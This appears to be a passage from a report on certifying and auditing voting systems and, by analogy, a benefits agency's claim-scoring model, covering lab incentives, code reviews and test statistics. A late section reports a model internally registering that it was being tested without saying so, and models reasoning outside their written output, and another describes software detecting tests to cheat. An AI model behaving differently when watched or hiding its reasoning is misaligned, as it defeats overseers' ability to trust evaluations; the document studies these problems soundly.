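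Secrecy has more to do with payment. Burstein and Hall report that a laboratory representative told the EAC in October 2006 that its clients required confidentiality and "own" the test results. No outsider could have compared two laboratories' reports and noticed the missing tests, as Freeman did. Payment does not explain the EAC's five months of silence about Ciber, because no manufacturer was paying the EAC.

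Weak supervision was probably the main cause of the labs' failures. Ciber had worked for years under a programme with unpaid auditors, and Freeman found Ciber's faults in a visit of less than a week. SysTest's paperwork was good enough for accreditation in 2007, but its problems were obvious once experts watched a test in person.

### A trial with polluting factories

The best causal evidence on how much payment matters on its own, which two case histories can't show, comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. Yet a factory could reportedly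 buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, when a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The other half continued to hire their own auditors. For the chosen factories:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random.
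- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings they would cover.
- In the second year pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

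Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. The new arrangement reduced these false reports by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at both groups of factories. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new arrangement, mainly because the dirtiest factories, which faced the heaviest penalties, had cut their emissions.

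The researchers tested the reforms as a bundle, so the trial does not show how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on one another, because back-checks alone give auditors a weak incentive when being known as lenient still wins them customers, and an assigned auditor will still cut corners if the fee does not cover the work. They also found signs that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but that evidence does not come from the random assignment.

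The results may not carry over fully to voting systems. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again ten days later, while many laboratory tests of voting systems involve interpreting a requirement. Gujarat's auditors also worked for less than the cost of an honest audit, and there is no sign that a $1 million test campaign is priced below the cost of honest testing. The safeguards are the closest parallel. Gujarat already had certification, penalties and limits on repeat business before the trial, and more than a quarter of its audits were still false.

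### Compulsory audits in New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, lets employers use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It bars auditors who helped build or use the software or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

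*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires. The investigators could not determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software influences decisions enough to be covered. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Employers' software may generally produce ratios this high, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them. An honest auditor can't correct for this, because the employer decides whether anyone sees the audit.

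New York's State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in 2025. City staff had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in about two years, perhaps partly because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law.

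A 2026 Illinois law requires large developers of the most capable general-purpose models to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law and their internal controls. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can have no financial tie to the developer except its fee, which cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written when the law was still a bill. The EAC's manual has much the same rule, and the Illinois law leaves the same gap, since a developer can replace a strict auditor the following year.

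The law also requires developers to publish audit results. But DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. If a developer blacks out an embarrassing passage, the developer and its chosen auditor may be the only ones who ever read it, even though an official in Freeman's position would need the full text.

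Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, presents a different objection, that the law requires auditors from a profession that does not yet exist. The EAC had a similar problem in 2006 and turned to laboratories already in the business, including Ciber. Illinois has until 2028 to avoid doing the same. Its law targets catastrophic risks from frontier models, so these audits would probably not cover a benefits agency's claim-scoring model.

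### Independence from more than the paymaster

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales and taking the lowest grade as the overall one. One scale measures who controls the auditor. Self-review gets a 0, review by another team in the same organisation gets a 1, and review by an outside company that the audited organisation pays gets a 2. To get a 3, the auditor must be appointed and paid by somebody else and have enforceable rights of access. Voting laboratories and most audits of algorithms would get a 2.

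Another scale measures what the auditor's tools have in common with the system under audit. If an auditor uses an AI model to check a system built on the same model, both may miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. More generally, if each misses a share p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss p² + ρp(1 − p). That is 12 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and the full 20 per cent at a correlation of 1, where the audit adds nothing. More auditors of the same kind would not help much, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them is worth less than two independent ones.

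The remaining scale measures whether the audited organisation could have altered the evidence. Logs that the vendor can edit prove little, no matter how independent the auditor is. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that a genuine record may still be incomplete, so they want each record to state what it covers and omits. For example, a vendor could hand over a genuine log of benefit claims that leaves out the month after a manager lowered the threshold.

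They calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on values they assumed for their model, not on measurements of real audits. They designed the scheme for AI agents that act with little supervision, and think a conventional audit is enough for software that scores an application for a human to decide. That seems too lenient for benefits decisions, where a busy official may simply follow the score. The questions about payment and evidence apply to a claim-scoring model as much as to an agent.

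### What each remedy would fix

Under a pooled-fee system, manufacturers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would use it to pay the laboratories. Manufacturers would no longer pay laboratories directly, but if they still chose which one to use, lenient laboratories would still get more work. The EAC could not set up such a fund by itself. In Roll Call's *The Facts About Voting System Test Labs*, a 2007 reply to Burstein and Hall, Wilkey wrote that the agency had no authority to collect testing fees, but would assign laboratories if Congress gave it the authority and the money to pay them. Nearly twenty years later, manufacturers still choose and pay the laboratories.

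When the regulator assigns laboratories, they can no longer attract customers by being lenient. This requires at least two competent laboratories and a fee that covers the work. In Gujarat, more auditors applied at a fee of 45,000 rupees than the trial could use. For benefits software, there may be too few qualified auditors at first.

Publishing reports is the cheapest remedy. Burstein and Hall wanted the EAC to publish all test plans and reports, including those for systems that failed, so that outsiders could learn which defects disqualified a system. The EAC now publishes test plans, but the laboratories must omit proprietary test cases (the step-by-step procedures) from their reports. Publication also helps only if someone competent reads what is published.

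Repeat testing can catch incompetent testers as well as lenient ones, so it could have exposed both Ciber and SysTest. Repeating an entire test campaign would cost about another $1 million. Repeating a random 20 per cent, as in Gujarat, would mean rerunning 1,200 to 1,600 of the 6,000 to 8,000 individual tests, and would cost about $200,000 if cost is proportional to the number of tests. For a claim-scoring model, a second auditor could rerun a fifth of the test claims and have qualified staff decide them afresh. An agency that can afford only one remedy should probably choose repeat testing, but Duflo and colleagues' argument about leniency suggests that it will work much better if the agency also stops vendors from choosing the auditor.

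### When the agency commissions the audit

The counties that use voting machines do not commission the federal tests, but a benefits agency would often commission the audit of its own model. Suppose the model refused 20,000 claims last year and an auditor finds that 8 per cent of a random sample of those claims were valid. The agency then probably owes money to about 1,600 people, and it has to find them, pay them and perhaps defend itself in court. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract therefore has a reason to report fewer errors. Making the agency pay for the audit instead of the vendor still leaves the auditor working for a customer that wants a good result.

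Britain's 2026 risk-management toolkit for public-sector AI refers to testing by people "independent from the AI project team". Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not specify how independent the testers must be. Someone who reports to the same director as the project team might qualify.

A state auditor or comptroller would be a better choice, because these offices already examine other parts of government and do not depend on the benefits agency for their budget. The office could choose the tester, pay for the work from a charge on each software contract, and receive the full report at the same time as the agency. If its own staff cannot test a model, it could hire a laboratory, which would then work for an office that does not have to defend the agency's decisions to refuse claims.

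## What source-code reviews found and missed

A tester free from manufacturers' influence may still look for the wrong thing. Laboratory staff read the source code of every voting system they tested under the federal standards. From 2003 on, computer scientists read some of the same manufacturers' code and found ways to change votes in systems that laboratories had passed.

### What the laboratories looked for

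Much of the code review under the 2002 standards concerned programming style. Programmers had to name any fixed value other than 0 and 1 and explain in a comment what each module (a self-contained piece of a program) was for. No more than half of the modules could be longer than 60 lines. These rules are sensible because untidy code is hard to maintain and makes it easier to hide something.

To find ways to change votes, a reviewer picks an attacker, such as a voter alone in the booth or a poll worker who stores a machine at home the night before the election, and works out what that person could feed into the machine and what the code would do with it. Unlike a review against coding conventions, which ends when every rule has been checked, this search has no set end point and stops when the reviewer runs out of time or ideas.

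The same line of code can pass a review for coding conventions and fail one for security. Diebold's AccuVote-TS, a paperless voting machine, encrypted its vote records with a secret key written into the source code. Every machine therefore had the same key, and anyone who saw the code could have read or rewritten the records. But the programmers had given the key a name, as the conventions required, so the line could pass the first review.

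### Diebold's leaked code

That key became public because Diebold left its code on an open internet server, where an activist found it in early 2003. In *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (2004), Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues read about 50,000 lines of the code without a machine to test. They also found that the smart card a voter inserts to call up a ballot had no cryptographic protection, so a voter could have made extra cards at home and voted several times.

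The key had not changed since at least 1998. Douglas Jones, a computer scientist who examined voting machines for Iowa, has said he warned the product's earlier owners about it in 1997. If so, an official examiner noticed the fault years before the leak but could not get it fixed, and the product still passed its laboratory tests.

### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

In 2007 Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state, commissioned the University of California to re-examine voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that the state had already approved. The work took about two months. The California Secretary of State lists four kinds of team:

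- Documentation reviewers read the manuals, the state's test data and the laboratories' reports.
- Source-code reviewers, 18 people in all, read the programs.
- Red teams, whose members play the part of attackers, tried to break into the machines.
- Accessibility reviewers checked whether people with disabilities, or who needed another language, could vote on them.

The source-code teams found serious security problems in all three systems. *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, by their leader, Wagner, gives examples that take little expertise to understand. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Sequoia invented its own password encryption, which amounted to adding a few letters to the end of the password. One passage in Diebold's code set aside memory for a single character and then wrote a whole file name there. This overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker can sometimes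 use the overflow to make the machine run other instructions.

The most serious finding was that one infected voting machine could infect the others across a county. After an election, counties using Hart's system connected each polling-place machine to a PC in the county office. The PC could install new software on the machine, which never checked whether the instruction was genuine. The PC's software had overflow faults, so someone who tampered with one machine could take over the PC when staff connected the two. The PC would then install the attacker's software on every machine connected afterwards. In Diebold's system, memory cards could carry an infection to the county office on election night and back to every polling place at the next election.

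Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007), in *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*, tested parts of this attack but did not have time to run it from start to finish. They stressed that Hart's open connections were "not bugs in the Hart software, but rather features intentionally designed" into it. This helps to explain how the system could pass a laboratory review, because a reviewer who compares code with its specification has no reason to object when the two match. The mistake was to trust whatever was at the other end of the cable, and nobody could have found that by checking modules one at a time.

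Hart's protection of the secret ballot failed in a similar way. Its machine stored votes in a scrambled order to keep anyone from matching them to the order in which people had voted. But it also logged a checksum for each vote record, a short number computed from the record's contents, in the original order. Anyone with both files could recompute the checksums and put the votes back in sequence. The machine would still have passed a laboratory test of whether it scrambled its records.

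The documentation reviewers found that the laboratories' reports described the tests in too little detail for a reader to judge whether the tests had been adequate. Freeman had found the same fault in Ciber's reports a year earlier.

Reviewers also kept finding faults that others had already reported. The Diebold team confirmed that the company had not fixed many of the most serious flaws from earlier studies. Inguva and colleagues criticised Hart for protecting a whole county's memory cards with one secret key, which an attacker could extract from a single machine. In 2025 Appel found that the machines in Hart's new Verity Vanguard system also shared one key per county, which they used to sign results.

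On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. Each polling place could have only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to count those machines' paper records by hand. Bowen also withdrew approval of a fourth system, ES&S's InkaVote Plus, because the company had not supplied what the reviewers needed in time. The system received conditional approval the following January, after a separate review of its code. California had a presidential primary in February 2008, and counties could not have replaced everything in six months, which probably explains why Bowen did not ban the other three outright.

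### Ohio's EVEREST study

Ohio published its own review, called EVEREST, in December 2007. It covered voting systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier, the new name for Diebold's voting business. The ES&S system alone had about 670,000 lines of code in a dozen programming languages. The academic teams subverted all three systems within weeks, often in ways that officials could not have detected. They started from California's findings on Hart and Premier and found further flaws in both.

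The study cost about $1.9 million, or a little over $600,000 per system. Adjusted for inflation, the cost per system is roughly the $1 million that people in the industry now quote for a laboratory's test campaign. The two jobs differ, but the similar cost suggests that laboratories had missed so much mainly because nobody had asked them to look for attacks, rather than because they had too little money.

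### The objection about election procedures

Manufacturers complained that these reviews were unrealistic. Sequoia objected that California had given experts unrestricted access to the company's machines and code for weeks, without the locks, seals, staff and tests that protect a machine during an election. Diebold had raised much the same objection to the 2003 study, and added that the leaked code was out of date.

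The manufacturers were partly right. Maryland, which was buying Diebold's machines, had the contractor SAIC check the 2003 findings against the state's procedures. SAIC concluded that those procedures reduced or removed many of the weaknesses, but it still rated the system at high risk of compromise. Inguva and colleagues accepted that officials could catch some of the attacks by examining the paper trail by hand. They declined to say whether California should use Hart's system, because the answer also depended on procedures they had not studied.

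The reviewers replied that a team may need weeks to find a flaw, but someone who already knows about it may need only a few minutes with a machine. A former employee could know about it, and so could anyone who had downloaded Diebold's code in 2003. The Ohio teams added that limited access to the equipment would have been enough to find most of the problems. Procedures also depend on reviews, since a county will guard a port more carefully if somebody has told it the port is dangerous.

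The reviewers had the stronger argument about certification, because a certificate covers the machine and counties vary in how well they follow procedures. But a flaw in the code is not evidence that anyone stole an election, and the reviewers did not investigate whether anyone had.

### A flaw in the Swiss Post system

Some Swiss citizens can vote online through a system run by Swiss Post. In February 2019 Swiss Post published the code of a new version, made by the Spanish company Scytl, and invited hackers to attack a test installation for four weeks. About 3,200 people signed up, and none managed to change a vote. In March three researchers who had read the code, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, showed how someone running part of the system could replace votes without being detected.

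Several servers in turn shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can trace a vote back to a voter. A server could replace votes while shuffling them, so each server must publish a mathematical proof that the votes coming out are the same as those that went in.

The proof relies on commitments. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and whoever made the commitment can reveal the value later but should not be able to change it. To commit to a number m, the server picks a random number r and publishes C = g^m × h^r, where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime. Nobody can work out m from C, and the server can't change m afterwards unless it knows the number x for which h = g^x.

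A server that knows x can cheat, because it can write C as g^(m + xr) and open it as any other number m′ by claiming that the random number was r′ = r + (m − m′)/x. The total m + xr stays the same, so the check passes. Scytl's code let each server generate these public numbers itself, without having to show that it did not know x. The published method of proof was sound only if the numbers came from an honest source, and formal review had passed the system even though its code did not ensure this.

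Swiss Post answered that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers and help from insiders. The American manufacturers had made the same objection, but it was weaker here because the purpose of the proof was to let people check the result without trusting Swiss Post's insiders.

Swiss Post withdrew its online voting system in 2019, and trials with a new one began in 2023. Under rules in force since July 2022, the Federal Chancellery commissions the main independent examinations itself and publishes the reports. Previously, the system's operator arranged its own certification. The Chancellery's examiners included Pereira and Teague. Swiss Post must also keep its code public and pay people who report flaws.

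### VotingWorks and public code

VotingWorks is a nonprofit that makes its code available online, in a market where three companies that guard their technology closely make most of the machines. It was the first to seek federal certification for a system based on public code, according to Levine (2025), in *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?*

SLI Compliance checked the code against VVSG 2.0 and VotingWorks's own coding standards. Bickley reports that the code is modular, handles errors sufficiently and is readable enough to maintain. The published evaluation of the code is five sentences long and similar to what a laboratory might have written in 2002. The laboratory did more security testing elsewhere, including 30 test cases on cryptography and 55 on system integrity, which covered threats such as tampering by suppliers.

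VotingWorks's code is public, but the laboratory's detailed findings on it are confidential. Bickley records only that VotingWorks resolved every issue, so an outsider can't tell how many issues the laboratory found or how serious they were.

The system also uses dozens of off-the-shelf packages, including the web browser Chromium, which is far larger than any voting program. The laboratory checks whether anyone has modified these packages and reads their code only if someone has. This is reasonable, since no laboratory could review a whole browser, but it means that the source-code review covers only a small part of the software running on the machine.

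Like published test reports, public code helps only if competent people read it. The Swiss flaw was found within about five weeks of the code's publication, partly because cryptographers were already interested in the system. But the Heartbleed flaw remained in OpenSSL for two years, even though the code was public and protected a large share of the world's websites. An agency that publishes its code should probably also pay for at least one hostile review.

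### What a review can and cannot establish

A review can find flaws but cannot show that none remain. The Ohio teams, for example, found new flaws in systems that California's reviewers had just studied.

Two independent reviews allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team caught 6 of the second team's 15, or 40 per cent. If it caught the same share of all the flaws, there are about 50. The teams found 29 different flaws between them, so they missed about 21. The true number is probably higher, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Ohio's results can't support such an estimate, because its teams had read California's.

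Reading code also does not establish that the machines run it. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how someone could alter a compiler so that it added a backdoor to the programs it produced, leaving no trace in their source code. The trusted build reduces this risk, and the Election Assistance Commission's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026) required VotingWorks and the laboratory to state, under penalty of law, that the build had taken place. If the code is public and the compiler always turns the same source into exactly the same file, outsiders could repeat the build and compare hashes, but a county could still install different software afterwards.

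### The readable part of a decision system

Most of the software at the benefits agency with the claim-scoring model is ordinary code. Programs collect a claimant's records from several databases, match them by name and number, fill in missing values, calculate income for each fortnight, pass the result to the model, compare the score with the two thresholds and send letters. A reviewer can read these programs the way the California teams read Diebold's code. A competent reviewer should be able to find a program that enters zero when an employer has not yet reported someone's hours, or a way for a manager to change a threshold without leaving a record.

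But the agency would get little from a review for coding conventions. Robodebt's income averaging and Hart's open connections were both designed into their systems, so a reviewer who compared the code with the specification would have passed them.

A useful review would adapt the search for attacks. The reviewer could start with a claimant instead of an attacker, perhaps a casual worker with two employers or someone who changed her name between two jobs, and trace what each program does with that person's records. Some attackers matter here, such as a clerk who could approve a friend's claim, but the harm more often comes from a rule that works as planned on people its designers did not think about. Such a review takes someone who knows benefits law as well as someone who can read code.

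Agencies will also object, much as the manufacturers did, that an official checks each flagged claim before anyone loses money. A reviewer should ask for evidence of what the procedures are and whether staff follow them, which is what SAIC looked at in Maryland.

### Reading a model's learned numbers

Some models are small enough to read. If a model scores a claim by adding up ten facts about it, each multiplied by a weight, a reviewer can see that living in a certain district adds 0.2 to the score, and can ask why. An agency that wants its system open to inspection can choose a model like this, and should if it performs about as well as a larger one.

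A large neural network contains billions of learned numbers, called weights, and no programmer wrote any of them for a stated purpose. Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it computes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one of the best-known teams. For years the team's main goal was to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour, which would have been the closest equivalent to reading source code.

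A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved away from this goal over the past year, towards work that can improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, according to Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

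Anthropic's team has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses two copies of the model. One copy receives the numbers inside the model at a given moment and describes them in text. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, which pushes the descriptions to carry information about the numbers. When they used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases where the model had internally registered that it was being tested but had not mentioned this in its output.

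The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so a description can be partly informative and still mislead. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also examine a model while it handles particular inputs, whereas someone who reads a benefits rule in ordinary code can often work out what it does to every possible claimant.

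Several popular interpretability methods also give plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) names this problem after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found parts of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. If a vendor explains how its model scores claims, a certifier could require the auditor to run the same method on a copy with random weights, and to reject the explanation if the one for the copy looks just as good.

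Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most of the individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of weights. If he is right, reviewers will have a much better starting point, but they will still have to work out how the neurons act together. Inguva and colleagues found Hart's worst faults in the way its components trusted one another, and a reviewer who understood each component separately could have missed them.

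Reading a language model's written reasons can't replace inspecting the model. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. If an agency used such a model to refuse claims, the explanation in the refusal letter might have little to do with how the model reached its answer. For now, a certifier has to judge a large model mainly by testing what it does.

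### Proving that everyone got the same rule

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to check a decision system without reading its code. It argues that publishing code is often not enough, since readers can miss faults and can't tell whether the agency used that code in a particular case. Publication may also be undesirable if fraudsters could use the code to avoid detection. Harlan Yu, one of California's Diebold reviewers, co-wrote the article.

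They want agencies to prove what they call procedural regularity, which means that an agency fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. The benefits agency could do this with commitments like those in the Swiss system:

1. Before it decides any claims, the agency publishes a commitment to its complete rule, including the model's weights and both thresholds.
2. For each claim, it publishes a commitment to the data it used, and lets the claimant check that the data are correct.
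3. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement here is that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives this result.

A claimant, or a charity acting for many claimants, can check the proof with a computer. If a manager quietly lowered the threshold for flagging from 0.6 to 0.5, the agency could not produce a valid proof for a claim flagged with a score of 0.55. It would have to publish a new commitment, and the date of the change would be public. A court could later order the agency to open the commitment and reveal the rule it had used. These proofs cover every decision, whereas a matching hash shows only which file is on a machine.

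The method works as well for opaque models as for simple ones, because nobody has to understand the rule to check that the agency followed it. This is also its main weakness, because the rule itself may be unlawful. The Australian government could have committed to Robodebt's averaging rule, applied it to everyone and proved that it followed the rule each time it raised an unlawful debt. An agency could also prove that its rule never uses a claimant's nationality, but the rule might still use a postcode that reveals much the same information.

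The proofs also do not show that the data are true. A claimant can correct her own address, but may not know that an employer reported her wages for the wrong month. The proofs do not cover what an investigator decides to do about a flagged claim. They can also take far more computing than the decision itself, especially for a large model. Somebody still has to read the code that produces and checks the proofs, because the flaw in the Swiss Post system was in code of this kind.

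## How much testing before use can show

A certifier who cannot understand a large model by inspecting it has to rely on tests, as laboratories and election officials largely do with voting machines. Clean results can prove a lot or very little, depending on how many cases the testers tried and how they chose them.

### The test before each election

Logic and accuracy testing dates from the early 1900s, when voting machines had a mechanical counter for each candidate. Counters sometimes jammed, so officials checked that each one advanced. Today they use a stack of marked ballots, called a test deck, to find broken scanners and mistakes in the file that describes the ballot.

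A badly marked deck will miss some of these mistakes. Suppose the file swaps two candidates and the deck contains five votes for each. The totals will still be right. If one candidate has four votes in the deck and the other has five, officials will see the swap at once. Walker, Bajaj and colleagues (2022), in *Logic and Accuracy Testing*, compared the rules of all fifty states. Every state requires the tests, but the details vary widely:

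| Requirement | States confirmed to have it |
|---|---|
| Detailed public instructions for the test | 22 |
| Testing every machine | 44 |
| Testing every ballot design | 32 |
| At least one vote for every candidate | 40 |
| A deck that would reveal two swapped candidates | 17 |
| Checking the maximum number of votes in each contest | 8 |
| Some ballots marked at random | 3 |

The true numbers for the stricter tests may be higher, because many states did not give clear answers. Some states, including California, tell counties to follow the manufacturer's instructions. One clerk told the researchers that she sometimes gave two candidates the same number of test votes because real elections can end in a tie and she wanted to test for that. With equal totals, her test could not show whether the file had swapped those two candidates.

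Pennsylvania scored 10 out of 10 for procedures, such as testing every machine in public, but only 1.5 out of 10 for the kinds of error its tests had to catch. In November 2023, voters in its Northampton County voted yes or no on keeping each of two judges. The machines printed the voter's answer for each judge beside the other judge's name. According to a letter from the ACLU of Pennsylvania (2023) and other groups, this affected only people who gave different answers for the two judges or left one blank. Votebeat reported that the county had tested only "yes-yes" and "no-no" ballots, which look the same with or without the swap. The manufacturer, ES&S, accepted that its staff had made the mistake, according to WHYY's *Voting machines in one Pennsylvania county flip votes for judges*.

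The head of Verified Voting, an election technology group, told Spotlight PA (2023) that testing every combination of yes and no votes should have caught the error. But officials would also have had to read each printout, because the totals would have matched. One ballot of each combination gives each judge two yes votes and two no votes, even if the judges' votes are swapped.

Testing is best at catching setup mistakes like this one. A wrong file affects every ballot of a certain kind, so a single well-chosen test ballot can expose it. Walker and colleagues list three other cases, one of them in Northampton again, in which mistakes in these files led officials to publish wrong initial results between 2019 and 2022. They think adequate tests would probably have prevented all three. Officials can also test how equipment handles mistakes that voters are likely to make. Michigan's tests before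 its 2026 primary included ballots with too many votes in a contest and ballots with votes in both parties' primaries (Roth 2026, *Election officials test accuracy of voting equipment ahead of primary*).

### How many tests a rare fault needs

Other faults strike only some of the time. Suppose a fault affects a share p of cases at random. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching it is therefore

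1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault affects 1 per cent of cases, 50 tests have only a 39 per cent chance of catching it. A 95 per cent chance requires 299 tests, or 2,995 if the fault affects 0.1 per cent of cases. As a rule of thumb, a fault that affects a proportion p of cases requires about 3/p tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

The rule also works in reverse. If a tester tries 100 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3 per cent. A result of no errors therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of cases tested.

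This arithmetic assumes that the tester draws cases at random from those the system will handle in use, and can recognise a wrong answer. It also assumes that the software handles test cases the same way as real ones.

### Faults that avoid the tests

According to Stark and Xie's *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019, later updated with 2020 turnout figures), these assumptions fail badly for ballot-marking devices. One device can serve about 140 voters a day, so 299 tests would take more than two days of its capacity. Even before the election, 300 tests would take about 25 hours per device.

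Stark and Xie then consider a situation much easier than any real one. A contest has 4,470 voters, the median turnout of American election jurisdictions in 2020, and the devices alter 23 votes. Moving 23 votes from one candidate to another changes the gap between them by 46, or just over 1 per cent of the vote, which can decide a close contest. Suppose auditors could pick any voter's printout and know whether it was right. They would still have to check about 545 printouts, or 12.2 per cent, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 23. (The formula above gives 581, because it allows for picking the same printout twice.)

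Only the voter knows whom they chose, so auditors have to test with simulated voters. Real voters differ in whom they vote for, what language and font size they use, how fast they vote, whether they use the audio interface and how often they change their minds. Suppose 2 per cent of voters use the audio interface and a fault alters half of their ballots. The fault then affects 1 per cent of all ballots, but 299 tests on the touchscreen would never find it. Five tests with the audio interface would have a 97 per cent chance of finding it.

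Testers should therefore try unusual interactions, but there are far too many combinations to test them all. A fault might appear only when someone votes slowly, by audio and in Spanish. To choose tests that match real behaviour, auditors would have to know how often voters use each combination. Stark and Xie calculate that auditors would need to watch more than a million voters in detail to guarantee a 95 per cent chance of catching changes to 5 per cent of votes, even if they could then run unlimited tests. Few jurisdictions have that many voters, and watching them would violate the secrecy of the ballot.

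Software written to cheat can also look for signs of a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years, reducing their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. A voting machine could check the date, or detect votes being entered at an unusually steady pace, and behave correctly until the election. Even a perfect score on many such tests would then not show how the machine will behave on election day.

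Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, is more optimistic and argues that reasonable auditing procedures can give officials confidence in these machines. One proposal is live testing, in which auditors cast test votes on some machines during the election. This makes a test harder to recognise if the auditors choose the machines and times unpredictably. Stark and Xie knew of no jurisdiction that had tried live testing.

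These numbers are for a skilled attacker who knows how officials test and how people vote. Ordinary bugs are often much easier to find. For example, 59 tests have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects 5 per cent of votes at random. Live testing would therefore be worth trying, but it cannot guarantee that the printouts are right in a close contest. An audit after the election would not reveal wrong printouts either, because it would count the same ones.

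Officials could instead count how many voters notice a wrong printout and ask for a new ballot. But if only 7 per cent of affected voters do so, a contest with a 1 per cent margin would need more than 450,000 voters for officials to reliably distinguish a machine fault from voters' ordinary mistakes, even under Stark and Xie's favourable assumptions. A benefits agency that relies on appeals to find its model's errors would have a similar problem, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

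### What the benefits agency would have to test

An earlier section suggested requiring the agency's model to refuse no more than 1 in 500 valid claims. A tester can show this with 95 per cent confidence if the model wrongly refuses none of 1,497 valid claims. But a model that wrongly refuses only 1 in 1,000, half the permitted rate, would pass that test just 22 per cent of the time. With about 9,700 valid claims and up to 12 wrongful refusals allowed, this better model would pass about 82 per cent of the time, while a model right at the limit would still pass only 5 per cent of the time. Qualified staff would have to decide all 9,700 claims without seeing the model's scores.

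A good average can also hide a group that the model treats badly. Suppose 1 in 300 valid claims comes from a casual worker with two employers. The sample of 9,700 would contain about 32 such claims. If the model wrongly refused a tenth of them, it would add only about three errors to the total and could easily pass.

Each group therefore needs its own sample. If the agency receives 4,000 valid claims a week, about 13 come from such workers, and it would take more than two years to collect 1,497. The agency could set a looser limit for small groups, since 59 claims without a wrongful refusal would rule out an error rate above 5 per cent. Collecting 59 claims would take less than five weeks, but the looser limit is 25 times the general one. The agency would also have to decide in advance which groups to test, and some of the worst-treated people may belong to a combination of groups that nobody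 thought to test.

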